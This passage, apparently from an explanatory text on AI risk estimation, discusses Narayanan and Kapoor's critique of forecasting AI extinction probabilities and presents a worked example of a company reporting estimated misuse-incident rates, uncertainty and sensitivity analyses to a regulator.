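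Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see three ways to justify a probability. Insurers use past cases, but no past event resembles human extinction caused by AI. Astronomers estimate the risk of a large asteroid impact by combining thousands of observed small impacts with a physical model, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and loss of control. The third way is personal judgement, which varies widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and a quarter of them gave figures close to zero.

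Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that forecasters' records cannot show who is right. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another gives the same probabilities but never goes below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the two forecast different events. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster scored better under the logarithmic rule, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. Under the Brier score, which averages squared errors, it would take about a trillion.

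These figures depend heavily on the test. If both forecasters answered the same questions, luck in the choice of events would cancel out, and about 100,000 questions would be enough under the logarithmic rule. If all the questions also had true probabilities below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. An organisation could collect that many over several years, so it could in principle detect overestimation of rare events. A harder problem is that skill at forecasting bank failures or earthquakes may not carry over to AI catastrophe.

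Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to work on it, and the logarithmic scoring rule gives an unlimited penalty to a forecaster who assigned 0% to something that happens. Both biases are plausible, but critics of the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can claim that it is low enough to ignore.

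Another reply is that a policy can often be justified without an agreed probability. A cheap measure, such as requiring companies to report serious incidents, may be worth having whether the risk is 0.25% or 12%. The objection is strongest for policies such as a ban on releasing open models, which might be justified at 12% but not at 0.25%, because the choice then depends on which forecasters the government believes.

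The objection is much weaker for the risks in the illustrative model, because studies can inform all three inputs. It still supports a rule that analysts should show which inputs come from measurements and which from opinion.

### A worked report

Suppose the company in the illustrative model has to report to the regulator, which tolerates a mean of at most 0.02 serious incidents a year. In *Uncertainties, intelligence, and risk management*, Paté-Cornell advises analysts to simplify their messages where appropriate, avoid large numbers of complex scenarios, and not present the most likely hypothesis as certain. The company's main results fit in one table.

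| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Serious incidents per year from misuse of the company's service, for the current version |
| Mean | 0.061, or one in 16 years |
| Median | 0.01, or one in 100 years |
| 90% interval for the rate | 0.0004 to 0.23, or from one in 2,500 years to one in four |
| Chance that the rate exceeds the limit of 0.02 | 36% |
| Chance of at least one incident | 4.4% next year; 22% in ten years if the rate stays constant |
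| Main driver of the uncertainty | s, the chance of getting past the safeguards (54% of the variance of ln r) |
| Source of the inputs | Judgement for n, s and f |

A one-sentence summary could be: "The estimated risk is three times the limit, and although the true rate is probably below the limit, there is about a 6% chance that it is more than ten times the limit."

The interval covers doubt about n, s and f within one model. The report should therefore show how the mean changes under other assumptions.

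| Change to the model | Mean of r |
|---|---|
| Bypasses come mostly from curious people who mean no harm (correlation of −0.5 between s and f) | 0.03 |
| None | 0.06 |
| Thieves may copy the system | 0.08 |
| 30% chance that tests missed some of the system's abilities | 0.21 |
| 30% chance that someone publishes a way around the safeguards | 0.23 |
| High values of n, s and f tend to occur together (correlation of 0.5 between each pair) | about 0.3 |

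The company fails in every row, so the regulator can refuse approval without deciding which row is right. That question matters more for what the company does next. The report should also state that the model gives no information about how bad the worst incident could be.

Finally, the report should state in advance what evidence would change the estimate. If the company ran 50 realistic test attacks and none got past the safeguards, the mean of r would fall to about 0.018, just below the limit. One successful attack in 50 would leave it at about 0.04. Writing this down before the tests makes it harder for the company to reinterpret a bad result. It also shows that even 50 clean tests would not bring the total below the limit, because thieves do not face the safeguards and theft would still add about 0.02 incidents a year. The company would need to secure its copies of the system too, and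 repeat the estimate when it releases a new version.
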